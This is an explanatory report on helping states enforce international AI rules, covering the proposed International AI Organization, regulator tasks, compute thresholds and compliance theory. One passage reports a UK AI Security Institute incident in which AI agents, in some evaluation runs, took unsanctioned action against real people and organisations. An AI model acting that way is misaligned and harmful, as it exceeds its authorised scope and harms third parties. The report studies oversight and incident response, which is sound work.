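# Capacity-building in international AI compliance: helping states enforce standards they lack the means to enforce

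## What a state needs in order to enforce AI rules

Capacity-building in international AI compliance is outside help that aims to make a state better able to enforce the international AI rules it has accepted within its own territory. It matters because an agreement between governments would leave most enforcement to national authorities, which differ enormously in staff, money and legal power. Civil aviation and shipping have worked this way for decades, and much of the evidence about helping weak regulators comes from them and other older fields.

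A hypothetical country of two million people signs an agreement that bars firms from training frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day and able to pose serious risks to public safety, without a licence. A year later, a foreign company opens a data centre outside the capital with 20,000 specialised AI chips, which it rents to customers. The government's AI office, staffed by a lawyer and a former telecoms engineer, has to find out whether any customer is training a frontier model there and, if so, whether it is the model described in that customer's licence. The staff cannot determine this from outside the building, and the operator declines to tell them, citing customer confidentiality.

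### Three reasons for breaking a rule

Suppose that six months later the office still knows nothing, and the state is in breach of the agreement. The government may not want to comply, because the data centre pays taxes, and the minister may have let the office know that nobody expects an inspection. Or the government may not know what the rule requires. It may be unsure whether "training" includes further training of a model that a customer downloaded, or whether a customer who splits the work between this site and one abroad needs a licence here. The remaining possibility is that the government wants to comply and understands the rule well enough, but cannot carry it out because neither official has the right to enter the building or the ability to interpret its records.

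A state may fail to enforce an AI rule because it is unwilling, unsure what the rule requires, or unable. These cases look the same from abroad, since no inspection report arrives in any of them, but they need different remedies. An unwilling government needs pressure or a reward, and a confused one needs an authoritative reading of the rule. Training courses and seconded engineers help only where inability is at least part of the problem. The causes also overlap in practice. For example, a government that does not want to find violations can keep its inspection office at two people and then say it lacks the means to enforce the rule.

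*Compliance* means that a state's conduct matches what an international rule requires of it, in practice as well as in law. *Regulatory capacity* is what a state uses to enforce rules: laws, an agency, trained staff, technical tools, money, and legal powers over firms in its territory. *Capacity-building* is outside help meant to increase that capacity, such as training, seconded experts, tools, money or help with drafting laws. *Capacity on paper* means laws, agencies and procedures that exist formally but do not produce inspections, decisions or penalties. The two-person office in the example has little more than capacity on paper, though an outsider counting institutions would include it because it has a name, a budget line and a statutory purpose.

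Outsiders often count institutions because they are easy to see. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), an assessment of 24 countries, defines readiness by publicly verifiable arrangements in areas such as law, standards and incident reporting. Even by that measure, most of the countries did better on institutions than on technical evaluation and verification. Public documents are also a poor guide to whether the arrangements lead to any enforcement. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, deals with this problem by assessing both whether each country has the required rules and whether its authorities carry them out effectively.

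### From an international rule to a national regulator

International agreements bind the states that join them, but generally not companies. If governments agree that nobody may train a frontier model without a licence, a company has a duty to apply for one only when a national law requires it. That law has practical force only if a national authority reads the applications, checks them and can punish false ones. In some legal systems a ratified treaty automatically becomes part of national law, but a court there still needs a statute that sets the fine and an agency that brings the case. If the law, the checks or the penalties are missing, the international rule has no effect in that country, even if the government signed it in good faith.

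In both aviation and shipping, a United Nations agency sets standards and audits states, while the states enforce the standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets minimum safety standards for civil aviation and audits how well states oversee their airlines, airports and aircraft. States license pilots and enforce the standards through their own aviation authorities. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) sets standards for shipping and audits its member states against them. It has no enforcement powers, so national governments enforce its rules on ships.

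*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed applying this model to AI, with an international body that would certify states and help them qualify. National regulators would still deal with the firms, partly because a local regulator can respond quickly to a violation. Secrecy is another reason, since states with leading AI companies do not want international inspectors inside those companies.

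### The tasks of an AI regulator

Trager and colleagues sketched a scheme that would require licences for frontier models above a certain amount of training computation, for the firms that train them, and for large data centres. A scheme like this would give a state seven tasks, some of them only implied. Passing the law, keeping a register of computing clusters and imposing fines are mostly work for lawyers and administrators, whom even small states employ. Testing models takes people whom AI companies are also trying to hire. Reviewing safety documents, protecting secrets and responding to incidents require both kinds of staff, and a government may find it hard to predict in what proportions.

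A state needs a law first, because the other tasks depend on the powers it grants. The law must let officials enter a data centre, demand records, order tests, keep what they learn confidential, and punish refusal. Drafting it is ordinary legislative work, and a small state can borrow much of the text from a larger one. Expertise does not make up for the lack of such a law. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in November 2023, tests advanced models, often before their release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained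 access after 17 days. Without a statute it could only wait, though a statute might not have settled a dispute of that sort between allies.

The regulator also has to know who owns large computing clusters and who is using them. Trager and colleagues would put most of this burden on the operators. A data centre with more than about 1,000 high-end chips would have to account for every chip it bought from the manufacturers, refuse service to unlicensed firms, and report when a customer trains a frontier model. The regulator would receive these reports and compare them with customs declarations, company registers and applications for grid connections. This is clerical work, and two officials could do much of it.

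Checking that the reports are true is much harder. Trager and colleagues suggested 10²⁴ arithmetic operations as an example of a licensing threshold, to be adjusted as algorithms improve. If each chip in the invented data centre can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run achieves 40% of that speed, the 20,000 chips together perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and cross the threshold in about 35 hours. An inspector who visits every three months would almost certainly miss the run. With a threshold a hundred times higher, the same data centre would need nearly five months, which is long enough for an inspector to notice, unless the customer divides the work among several sites to keep each below the reporting limit. Trager and colleagues anticipated that tactic, and they also wanted regulators to be able to confirm that a declared project ran on the declared hardware. They pointed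 to a scheme by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, in which chips save occasional snapshots of a model during training and an inspector later compares the snapshots with the developer's account of the run, which few civil servants anywhere could do.

A register of this kind can also miss a firm that runs a dangerous model it didn't train. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so a firm that has obtained a copy could use it on a cluster too small to appear in the register.

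A state needs administrators to obtain safety documentation and technical experts to evaluate it. Under the licensing scheme, a firm would submit a description of its training procedure, data, hardware and other aspects of the project before training begins. An administrator can set the format and deadline and follow up on late filings. Evaluating a filing takes someone who can recognize what is missing. For example, a developer might truthfully report that its model refused every request for help with a cyberattack. An expert would ask whether the testers had also tried the model with its safeguards switched off, since someone who steals the model may be able to remove them. An official without that background may well find the report reassuring.

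The most demanding work is testing, and even a rich state struggles with it. According to the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026), the AI Security Institute has grown to over 100 technical staff, has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing a simulated company network called Zero Energy, its hardest test of whether an AI model can break into a well-defended system. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build the network and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no planted weakness for models to find.

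In the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the target system in all 12 attempts, and the slightly older GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that ran to completion. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the staff had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer". *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) makes clear that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what members of the public can do with them. A configuration mistake had also given the models more access at the start than the designers intended. These qualifications are part of the difficulty, because a foreign official who wanted to rely on the result would have to know about both and judge how much they matter. The test can still distinguish between models, since the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but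 it was already too easy to measure the limits of the strongest models when it was first used.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168 in model usage, so a dozen runs come to roughly $2,000, and the British institute tested the model over four days in November. Nearly all the expense lay in the months of skilled work beforehand. A small state that could borrow a finished test might therefore run it quite cheaply, and the institute already gives away its testing software, Inspect, which several other national institutes use. The state would still need someone to secure access to the model and to recognise when a borrowed test has become too easy. Any state would find that person hard to hire. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the British institute has drawn strong technical staff into government while paying less than private companies do, but a two-person office without its reputation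 would probably find this harder.

A regulator must be able to protect the confidential material that developers give it. That may include training methods, descriptions of unrepaired weaknesses, and perhaps access to the model itself. Trager and colleagues worry that states with less advanced AI industries could use an international monitoring body to learn technological secrets, as some historians believe happened with the International Atomic Energy Agency. A national regulator faces the same risk, as well as ordinary theft. Rules on who may see a file and criminal penalties for leaking one are administrative matters, but defending the office's computers requires specialists. The Zero Energy result suggests that this defence is getting harder, although a simulated network is an imperfect guide to a real one. Poor security also hampers the regulator's other work, because it gives developers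 a good reason to withhold documents.

A state needs people who can notice an AI incident and work out what went wrong. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes a failure in the institute's own testing. On 28 July its security team detected unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine evaluation, in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) were trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge with access to the open internet. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of detecting it, then established that in 10 of the 122 runs of the challenge an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. This required monitoring already in place, staff who could interpret unusual traffic, the authority to stop the work, and records complete enough to reconstruct all 122 runs. A national regulator would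 usually depend on a call from the company involved, which it may not get if the law doesn't require companies to report incidents. Writing that requirement and staffing a phone line cost little, yet fewer than 30% of the countries in the World Internet Conference's assessment had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

Finally, the regulator must be able to impose meaningful penalties on firms that break the rules, and in a small country those firms will usually be foreign. Calculating a fine takes no knowledge of AI, but a fine based on a company's sales within a country of two million people could be smaller than the cost of obeying the law. British online safety legislation addresses this problem by allowing the communications regulator, Ofcom, to impose penalties of up to £18 million or 10% of global revenue, according to DSIT. A small state can easily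 copy that clause into its own law, but collecting the money is harder if the company has no bank account, office or staff within reach of the state's courts.

In the invented example, the two officials have some leverage over the data centre because it stands on their territory and the government can withdraw its operating permit. They have less over the customer that rents the chips. It may own nothing in the country, it can move its next training run elsewhere within days, and losing two million potential users would matter little to it. Training the officials would not fix this, because the weakness comes from the small size of the country's market. A small state can overcome it only by acting together with larger ones.

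## The proposal for an international AI body that certifies states and helps them qualify

Trager and colleagues proposed a way for small states to act together with larger ones. Governments would found an International AI Organization (IAIO), which does not exist today, to certify whether each state regulates frontier AI adequately. Certified states would trade AI products and chips with one another but not with other states. Their data centres would have to refuse unlicensed firms, and a firm's licence would depend partly on its past compliance. A customer that defied the two officials in the invented country might therefore struggle to rent chips anywhere else.

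### Standards, certificates and trade

The scheme starts from a short list of minimum standards. Trager and colleagues expected governments to keep disagreeing about issues such as privacy, so they limited the common rules to threats to public safety, where they thought interests overlap most. Each government could choose its own legal mechanism as long as it met the minimum. Governments would still have much to negotiate, including how much computation a model's training must use before regulation applies. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that proposed thresholds ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. The threshold would largely determine how much help states need, because a low one brings many more firms and data centres under supervision.

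The next step is jurisdictional certification, in which the IAIO assesses each state. A state would have to show that it had written the standards into its law and could reliably enforce them. The assessors would probably look at results too, as assessors of anti-money-laundering controls do. Testing enforcement would reveal which states had capacity only on paper. The invented country could copy a neighbour's licensing statute within months, but its two-person office would still fail the enforcement test.

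The proposal uses trade to give states a reason to seek certification. Under this market-access condition, as this report calls it, certified states would admit AI products only if every place in the supply chain was certified, and they could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to uncertified states. The export rule looks easier to apply because a chip is a physical object that only one owner can hold at a time. The import rule is harder to apply because a product may contain a model trained anywhere, which a port inspector cannot see the way they can see a ship's flag, and a service delivered over the internet never passes through a port. Trager and colleagues acknowledged that software is difficult to control and thought that existing export-control rules would have to develop further to cope with it.

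The last element makes enforcement a condition of certification. International penalties usually depend on some government volunteering to take on the burden of punishing a partner, and each government would rather leave that to the others. Under this proposal, a state that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate, so exclusion would happen by default and governments would have to organise to prevent it. Trager and colleagues saw two drawbacks. The founding states would need more political will to sign up, and if one large market left, other states could follow, leaving only a voluntary version of the rule.

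Compulsory enforcement also gives weak states more work. Besides the seven tasks of an AI regulator, a government that could barely supervise one data centre would have to find out where imported AI products came from and stop the re-export of chips to uncertified neighbours.

### Why the market condition creates a need for help

Suppose two countries fail the IAIO's assessment in the same year. One government does not want to enforce the rules. The other has passed the law and advertised for inspectors but found none it can afford. Both lose access to new chips and to foreign customers for their AI products. The first government can regain access by deciding to enforce the rules. The second is already willing but lacks the money, and exclusion deprives it of some of the revenue that might have paid for inspectors.

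The certified states gain little from this penalty. Chips already in the poor country keep running, with no competent regulator and fewer commercial ties through which anyone could influence their owners. Other poor states would also learn from it that joining is risky. There may be a legal problem too. Trager and colleagues argue that world trade law permits such safety restrictions as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably. A ban that followed a serious offer of help would be easier to defend on those terms than one imposed on a country because it is poor.

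*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion by considering access to AI. Future regulations may keep powerful AI out of countries that govern it badly, and developers may hesitate to sell there because they fear misuse, theft or the cost of complying with unusual rules. Helping a country implement international standards removes these obstacles and so widens access to advanced AI. Ho and colleagues add that technical and financial support may persuade states to take part. Ho, Trager and Carnegie also co-wrote the IAIO proposal, so this paper is not independent support for it.

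A certificate may also be worth less than it seems. Trager and colleagues treat certification as necessary for receiving chips but probably not sufficient, because exporting governments already weigh other factors, often geopolitical ones. A poor state could spend years qualifying and still be refused chips because of a dispute between larger states. Ho and colleagues also warn that the obstacles to benefiting from AI go much deeper than access, and include education and infrastructure. A country without enough electricity to run the chips would gain little from a certificate.

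### Building a regulator or borrowing one

Trager and colleagues proposed two kinds of help for weak states. One is ordinary capacity-building, in which the IAIO would, at a state's request, help it build a regulatory system by seconding experts and finding partner governments willing to assist. ICAO arranged similar help for Kyrgyzstan after a 2016 audit, with specialists from four countries. In the invented country, a seconded engineer might spend two years helping officials write inspection procedures, going with them to the data centre and training recruits.

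The other is monitoring as a service. The IAIO's own staff would examine firms on behalf of the state where those firms operate, and the state would impose any penalties. The state would be delegating part of its oversight while staying responsible for it. IAIO inspectors would read the data centre's records, compare them with the customer's licence and report any mismatch to the two officials, who would fine the operator or recommend that the government withdraw its permit. Trager and colleagues thought this would suit states that could not afford a technical agency, were in a hurry to enter the market or could not keep sensitive data safe.

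They expected the service to save a state three kinds of cost:

- the initial cost of building a technical monitoring agency
- the continuing cost of maintaining that agency and updating it as the standards change
- the cost of keeping its cybersecurity up to date

These savings are plausible for testing, because many states could share a finished test such as Zero Energy. They would be smaller for inspections, since inspectors would still have to visit each site and read its records.

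If a secondee trains four inspectors and two of them stay, the country has two inspectors, whereas a country whose firms the IAIO has monitored for ten years may be no better able to do the work itself when the IAIO withdraws. But the monitoring service could start much sooner, and it would not collapse when a newly trained official left for a better-paid job at an AI company. Neither kind of help would do much about a minister who ignores what the inspectors find, so Trager and colleagues required a credible link between the IAIO's monitoring and the state's own penalties. A state would still need lawyers and an agency with powers, so many small countries could sensibly rely on the IAIO for monitoring and use secondees to build the rest.

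The monitoring service creates a conflict of interest. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO might find it cheaper to certify states that use its own monitors, presumably because it would already know the quality of their work. But an organisation that missed a violation in a data centre would have a reason to overlook it when assessing the country. They also quote Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who compared his agency to a lift inspector and doubted that an inspection by the lift's owner would be as credible. The same doubt applies to an IAIO that checks its own monitors' work. Their sketch assigns certification and monitoring to separate parts of the organisation, which would help, though both would answer to the same governing body.

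Funding is another gap, since Trager and colleagues say that developing states could take part at low cost but don't say who would pay the rest. The researcher Rumman Chowdhury has suggested that AI companies should fund a global governance body without attaching conditions. Maas and Villalobos (2023) record her suggestion in *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new AI institutions.

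### What later proposals kept, changed and dropped

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) is the later proposal closest to the original. An international agency would certify national regulation of frontier AI, and a state without a certificate could not import advanced chips. Because the penalty applies to chips, enforcing it doesn't require tracing models inside products. Belfield treats help for other countries as part of benefit-sharing, which the agency would promote alongside its monitoring. This changes the purpose of that help, since a country can receive a good deal of AI technology without becoming any better at regulating it.

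Scholefield and colleagues reviewed the IAIO and recommended a treaty without state certification. Under their treaty, a network of national AI safety institutes would audit models, and member states would have to pause development of any model the institutes judged too dangerous. Their review mentions a suggestion for regional institutes to serve states that lack expertise, which would be another way of borrowing a regulator. Their proposed treaty includes no duty to help such states.

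A UN-centred plan keeps international review of states but replaces the trade penalty with a reputational one. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025) proposes continuously assessing each country and linking the results to its international standing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-led the work, also co-authored the IAIO proposal. The World Internet Conference complains that developing countries bear heavy compliance burdens with little say over the rules. It wants duties to vary with a country's development and technological capacity, and international organisations to assist weaker countries. A poor state would need less help under this plan, because its duties would be lighter and the penalty for failure smaller. The danger is that a country with light duties could still host a very large data centre.

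*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a first failure to comply would lead to compulsory remediation and closer monitoring before any punishment. This would give a willing but poor state time to repair its faults, but would not supply the engineers to do the work. The paper also quotes a call for technical and financial assistance to help the Global South build and operate its own AI computing infrastructure. People often call this capacity-building too, but it could make a regulator's job harder by giving it more data centres to monitor.

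Other recent proposals would certify AI systems rather than states. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes that accredited third parties certify systems, which would give the firms that own those systems easier entry to foreign markets. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) says independent certification can operate while regulation catches up, and cites a pilot programme that Connecticut created by law in June. A state without engineers could rely on such certificates instead of testing systems itself, but it would still need a regulator to deal with firms that never applied for one.

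Some of the most detailed recent plans for enforcing an international agreement specify the equipment in more detail than the national agencies that would use it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight such plans and sorted their measures into 34 categories, from on-site inspectors to satellite surveillance. None of the categories is help for a national regulator. This does not prove that the idea has lost support, because the comparison left out papers about institutional design and considered only technical feasibility.

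### Few developers, many states

A sceptic could say the IAIO would help the wrong countries. In the 2022 figures that Trager and colleagues used, the United States produced 16 significant machine-learning systems, the United Kingdom eight, China three, and no other country more than two. Belfield thinks international governance can focus on five to ten very large companies. If he is right, an extra engineer in Washington or Beijing would probably do more for safety than one in a country of two million people.

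However, the location of developers is a poor guide to the location of computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which estimated that there were 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners, and would fill 168 data centres the size of the invented one. The figures cover only ownership, so they do not show how many chips, including those with well-known American owners, are in countries with weak regulators.

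The number of capable actors is also likely to grow. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million would cost $1 million four years later. Users of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, don't have to pay for training at all. Firms might also move to states with lax rules, much as shipowners register vessels under flags of convenience, and governments might weaken their rules to attract them, though for AI this is still mostly a prediction.

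If computing power spreads far enough, though, even a better-trained regulator may not be able to find it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as violations require less computing power, the search for hidden facilities is the first part of enforcement to become unworkable. Satellites can reliably detect sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 high-end chips. The invented data centre would be visible from orbit, but one with 1,000 chips, the size at which Trager and colleagues would start to require a licence, would use only about 1 megawatt.

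A local official with access to electricity records and building permits has a better chance of finding the smaller site. Help for national regulators may therefore be most valuable while dangerous work still requires hundreds or thousands of chips, and much less valuable if that work ever fits in an ordinary office. This is a reason to prioritize countries that host large clusters or soon will, rather than spread assistance evenly.

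### Secrets that training can spread

Teaching people to regulate a dangerous technology can also teach them how to use it. Trager and colleagues cite Matthew Fuhrmann's *Atomic Assistance*, which argues that civil nuclear aid under the "Atoms for Peace" programmes caused insecurity. An AI regulator might learn how developers train their models or how to add abilities to a model after release. A tester who learns to get dangerous advice out of a model has a skill that criminals would also want. The IAIO's computers would also be a target, since a single theft could capture information collected from several countries.

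The IAIO's design deals with part of this problem by leaving the most advanced firms to regulators in their home states. Trager and colleagues also drew on the example of the IAEA, which needed national intelligence about secret nuclear sites after the Gulf War and had to reassure the governments that supplied it. The agency made staff sign non-disclosure agreements, let only a few people see the intelligence and punished breaches. A state could also recommend an AI standard to the IAIO without explaining the technical reason, although other governments would then have less reason to adopt it. Trager and colleagues expected such measures to reduce the problem but not fully solve it.

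Much of the help that weak states need would reveal little sensitive information. A secondee can explain how to draft a power of entry, keep a register of chips or calculate a fine without knowing any developer's secrets. Some tests are also fairly safe to share, such as a check on whether a model will give instructions for terrorism. Advanced testing is more sensitive, and monitoring as a service seems safer than training for this work because fewer people would need to learn the methods.

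The service could, however, undo some of the protection that the IAIO's design provides. A leading American company might rent the hypothetical data centre to train its next model. If the host country had handed its monitoring to the IAIO, international inspectors would be examining the kind of firm that the proposal is designed to shield from them. The US government would probably object, and could insist on doing the inspection itself or press the company to train elsewhere. If the company left, the small state would lose the business despite having followed the rules.

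### Rival powers

The United States and China might never agree on the standards, and each might suspect the other of using the IAIO to study its companies. Trager and colleagues admit that the most powerful states' interests diverge more in AI than in aviation or in preventing other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The World Internet Conference, whose contributors are mostly Chinese, objects to export controls and to rules made by what it calls "small cliques". Those complaints could largely apply to the IAIO, which could withhold chips from outsiders and might begin with a few members.

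The proposal's main answer to rivalry is nevertheless to start small. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major states could agree on partial standards and let the trade rules attract others. Technical cooperation may also survive political hostility. Maas and Villalobos report a finding by von Ingersleben that American and Chinese experts readily work together on technical AI standards, while their governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones. This is encouraging for a common format for reporting training runs, for example, but it is weaker evidence on whether either government would lend its best testers to an organisation that its rival helps to run.

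Ho and colleagues note that small clubs make decisions more easily but may find it harder to recruit other countries later. China proposed its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in 2025, so a poor state could one day face two organisations with different standards, each offering training and controlling access to a market. Some states might get more help by bargaining with both. Others would have to choose one, and inspectors trained for one system might need retraining for the other.

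### The limits of the aviation and shipping analogy

Trager and colleagues argue that the success of similar regimes in other industries makes an IAIO more credible. They point out that civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944, the year governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Aircraft and navigation also improved greatly in that time, so the comparison cannot show how much of the decline was due to ICAO, let alone to its help for weak regulators.

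AI also changes faster than aircraft or ships. An aviation inspector can learn to check a type of aircraft and use that knowledge for decades. Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that the previous year's frontier models were already outdated and widely available. Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation that governments revise computing thresholds as often as every couple of months, which could mean a dozen changes during a two-year secondment.

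The methods are also less settled. An aviation authority can certify that an aircraft is fit to fly, but Britain's AI Security Institute stated in 2024 that its evaluations could not certify a model as safe, according to Scholefield and colleagues. An IAIO would therefore certify that a state had carried out reasonable checks, with little assurance that the checks worked. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that several international proposals depend on tools that are not ready for official use, such as chips that measure their own activity and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. Nobody can yet train inspectors to use these tools reliably.

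Some of a regulator's capacity would last longer. A legal right to enter a data centre will be useful whatever the next model can do, and so will a register of chip owners or an official who knows how to build a court case. Tests and thresholds go out of date fastest, but the IAIO could update those centrally for every state that used its monitoring service. This would work only if the IAIO acted quickly. Ho and colleagues warn that international standard-setting tends to be slow, and Trager and colleagues suggest a private or public-private organisation partly for this reason. If the IAIO fell behind, every state that relied on its monitoring would be using the same outdated tests.

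## Theory: do states break rules because they cannot comply or because they will not?

The plan for an IAIO that trains inspectors and lends out monitors assumes that many governments would enforce AI rules if they could. Since the early 1990s, lawyers and political scientists have argued about whether most breaches happen because states cannot comply or because they will not, drawing mainly on evidence from treaties on arms, trade and the environment.

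### The case for help

The argument that most breaches are not deliberate comes from *On Compliance*, by Chayes and Chayes (1993). They assumed, without claiming to have proved it, that states tend to keep their agreements. They pointed out that nobody knows how to weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against its unbroken respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. But they thought the assumption plausible for three reasons. Governments lack the time to keep recalculating whether each treaty still serves their interests, so officials normally follow the existing rule. States need not sign treaties that go against their interests. And governments take such care over the wording of a treaty that they must expect it to bind them.

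If governments mean to comply, most breaches must have causes other than defiance, and one of these is unclear rules. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union required each country to place early-warning radars on its periphery. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and it was debatable whether this met the requirement. Making treaties longer and more precise does not remove the problem, because precise wording creates loopholes.

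Limited capacity is the explanation that matters most for an IAIO. Any government, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But to comply with a treaty that cuts sulphur dioxide emissions by 30%, a state has to change what power stations and drivers do, which takes regulations, scientists, inspectors and money. An AI licensing rule also requires a state to change what others do, so it takes similar resources.

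Chayes and Chayes give an example from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to cut the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Four years later, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of the main chemicals. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not report fully without technical help. Rich states also have gaps in enforcement. Inspectors in Iraq discovered that its nuclear weapons programme had used suppliers in the United States and West Germany, both of which had export controls meant to prevent this.

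The last explanation is time. A new regulator takes years to build, so an audit soon after a treaty takes effect may mistake a delay for a breach. Treaty drafters often allow for this by starting with light duties. The first ozone convention, in 1985, required little more than cooperation on research. Two years later governments agreed to halve consumption of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to end it by that date. AI regulators may not have that long, because computing thresholds go out of date quickly.

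Chayes and Chayes therefore recommended technical and financial assistance, more openness about what each state is doing, and better ways of settling disputes about what a treaty means. They also thought that a treaty could survive a fair number of breaches, much as American police tolerate drivers who go ten miles an hour over the limit. Such tolerance is riskier for frontier AI, where a single unlicensed training run might do serious harm.

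They did not rule out coercion in flagrant cases, but they preferred to keep asking a suspect state for its reasons and to deal with each one until the state had to obey the rule or defy it openly. When the Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, 700 kilometres from the nearest border, it maintained for years that the radar tracked objects in space, but it eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Help has a second use in this process, because a government that has received engineers and money can no longer claim to lack them.

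### Why a good compliance record may mean little

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that states mostly comply and rarely punish those that don't, but denied that this shows punishment is unnecessary.

They explained why with a story about school orchestras. A school board member who has supported cuts to music budgets attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a neighbouring district that made no cuts. The orchestras in both districts make few mistakes, although hers rehearse 75% less. She concludes that rehearsals make no difference. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler. Unless she allows for the difficulty of the pieces, she cannot judge the effect of the cuts from the number of mistakes.

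Governments choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect members to break constantly. The treaties that exist are therefore a biased sample. Compliance would be high and punishment rare whether states would keep any agreement without the threat of penalties or sign only agreements that need no penalties, so the compliance record cannot show which explanation is right.

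In *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, Raustiala (2000) concludes that compliance is a poor measure of whether a rule has changed anyone's behaviour. He explains that for most of the history of the whaling treaties, the quotas roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch. Recorded compliance was nearly perfect, although evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its figures, and the quotas were so high that the whale population crashed. Raustiala also points to former Soviet states that met their duties under environmental treaties because their economies had collapsed.

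Downs and colleagues call an agreement deep if it requires states to depart far from what they would have done without it. They show why depth matters with a model of two trading countries. Without an agreement, each country charges a 100% tariff on the other's goods. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more in the short run by secretly keeping its own tariff high while the other cuts. The only deterrent is the threat that the cheated country will raise its tariff again for some number of periods.

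Under the model's assumed payoffs, and with each future period worth 95% as much as the one before, a threat of two periods of punishment is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut. As the cuts get larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, so the threat has to grow too. Even a threat never to cooperate again cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%. Different assumptions would change these numbers, but a deeper agreement would still need a stronger threat.

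Some evidence suggests that governments act as if they believed this. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs 1998) reports on 50 environmental agreements to which the United States was a party. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions beyond non-binding arbitration, five had vague ones, and ten named a specific sanction or procedure. The correlation between an agreement's depth and the strength of its enforcement was 0.74, where 1 is a perfect correlation. However, Downs measured depth by how much behaviour had changed since each agreement began, which includes changes that states might have made anyway. He calls the measure crude, and the correlation cannot show that penalties caused the changes.

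Some well-known breaches are hard to blame on confusion or poverty. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, Japan's cruiser Atago was 20% larger than announced, and two American aircraft carriers came to nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000. Both countries had some of the best shipyards in the world. In several fisheries, developed states could have afforded to monitor their fleets but saw no reason to restrain them while other countries' boats kept fishing. Downs and colleagues say they chose such cases as prominent counterexamples, not typical ones. The cases refute the idea that penalties never matter, but they do not show that most breaches are deliberate.

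Both sides cite the regulation of oil tankers. From 1954, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges were between three and thirty times the limit. In 1978 the IMO switched to requiring separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance rose to nearly 100%. Chayes and Chayes argue that the new rule worked because officials could easily check it. Downs and colleagues add that a port could now detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, far more than the usual fines. The two explanations are compatible, because detention is a credible threat only when an inspector can see that a tank is missing. A rule that every large data centre must register its chips would likewise be easier to check, and therefore to enforce, than a rule about how customers train their models.

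Downs also points out that a government partly chooses how much capacity it has, and that politicians often find the means for better oversight after a scandal. He warns that if breaking a rule brings in money and experts, governments may conclude that breaking it is not so bad. Aid that arrived before the first audit, or that ended if the state made no progress, would carry less of this risk.

### What kind of agreement AI safety rules would be

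AI rules would vary in how much they tempted states to cheat. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios about AI safety, treats setting standards as a coordination game, like agreeing which side of the road to drive on, where nobody gains by breaking the agreement alone. It treats adopting safe practices as a "stag hunt", in which everyone does best if all are careful, but a state that is careful alone ends up worse off than if it had not been. It treats a race for more capable systems as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. This classification is an assumption of the scenarios and not a finding about real governments.

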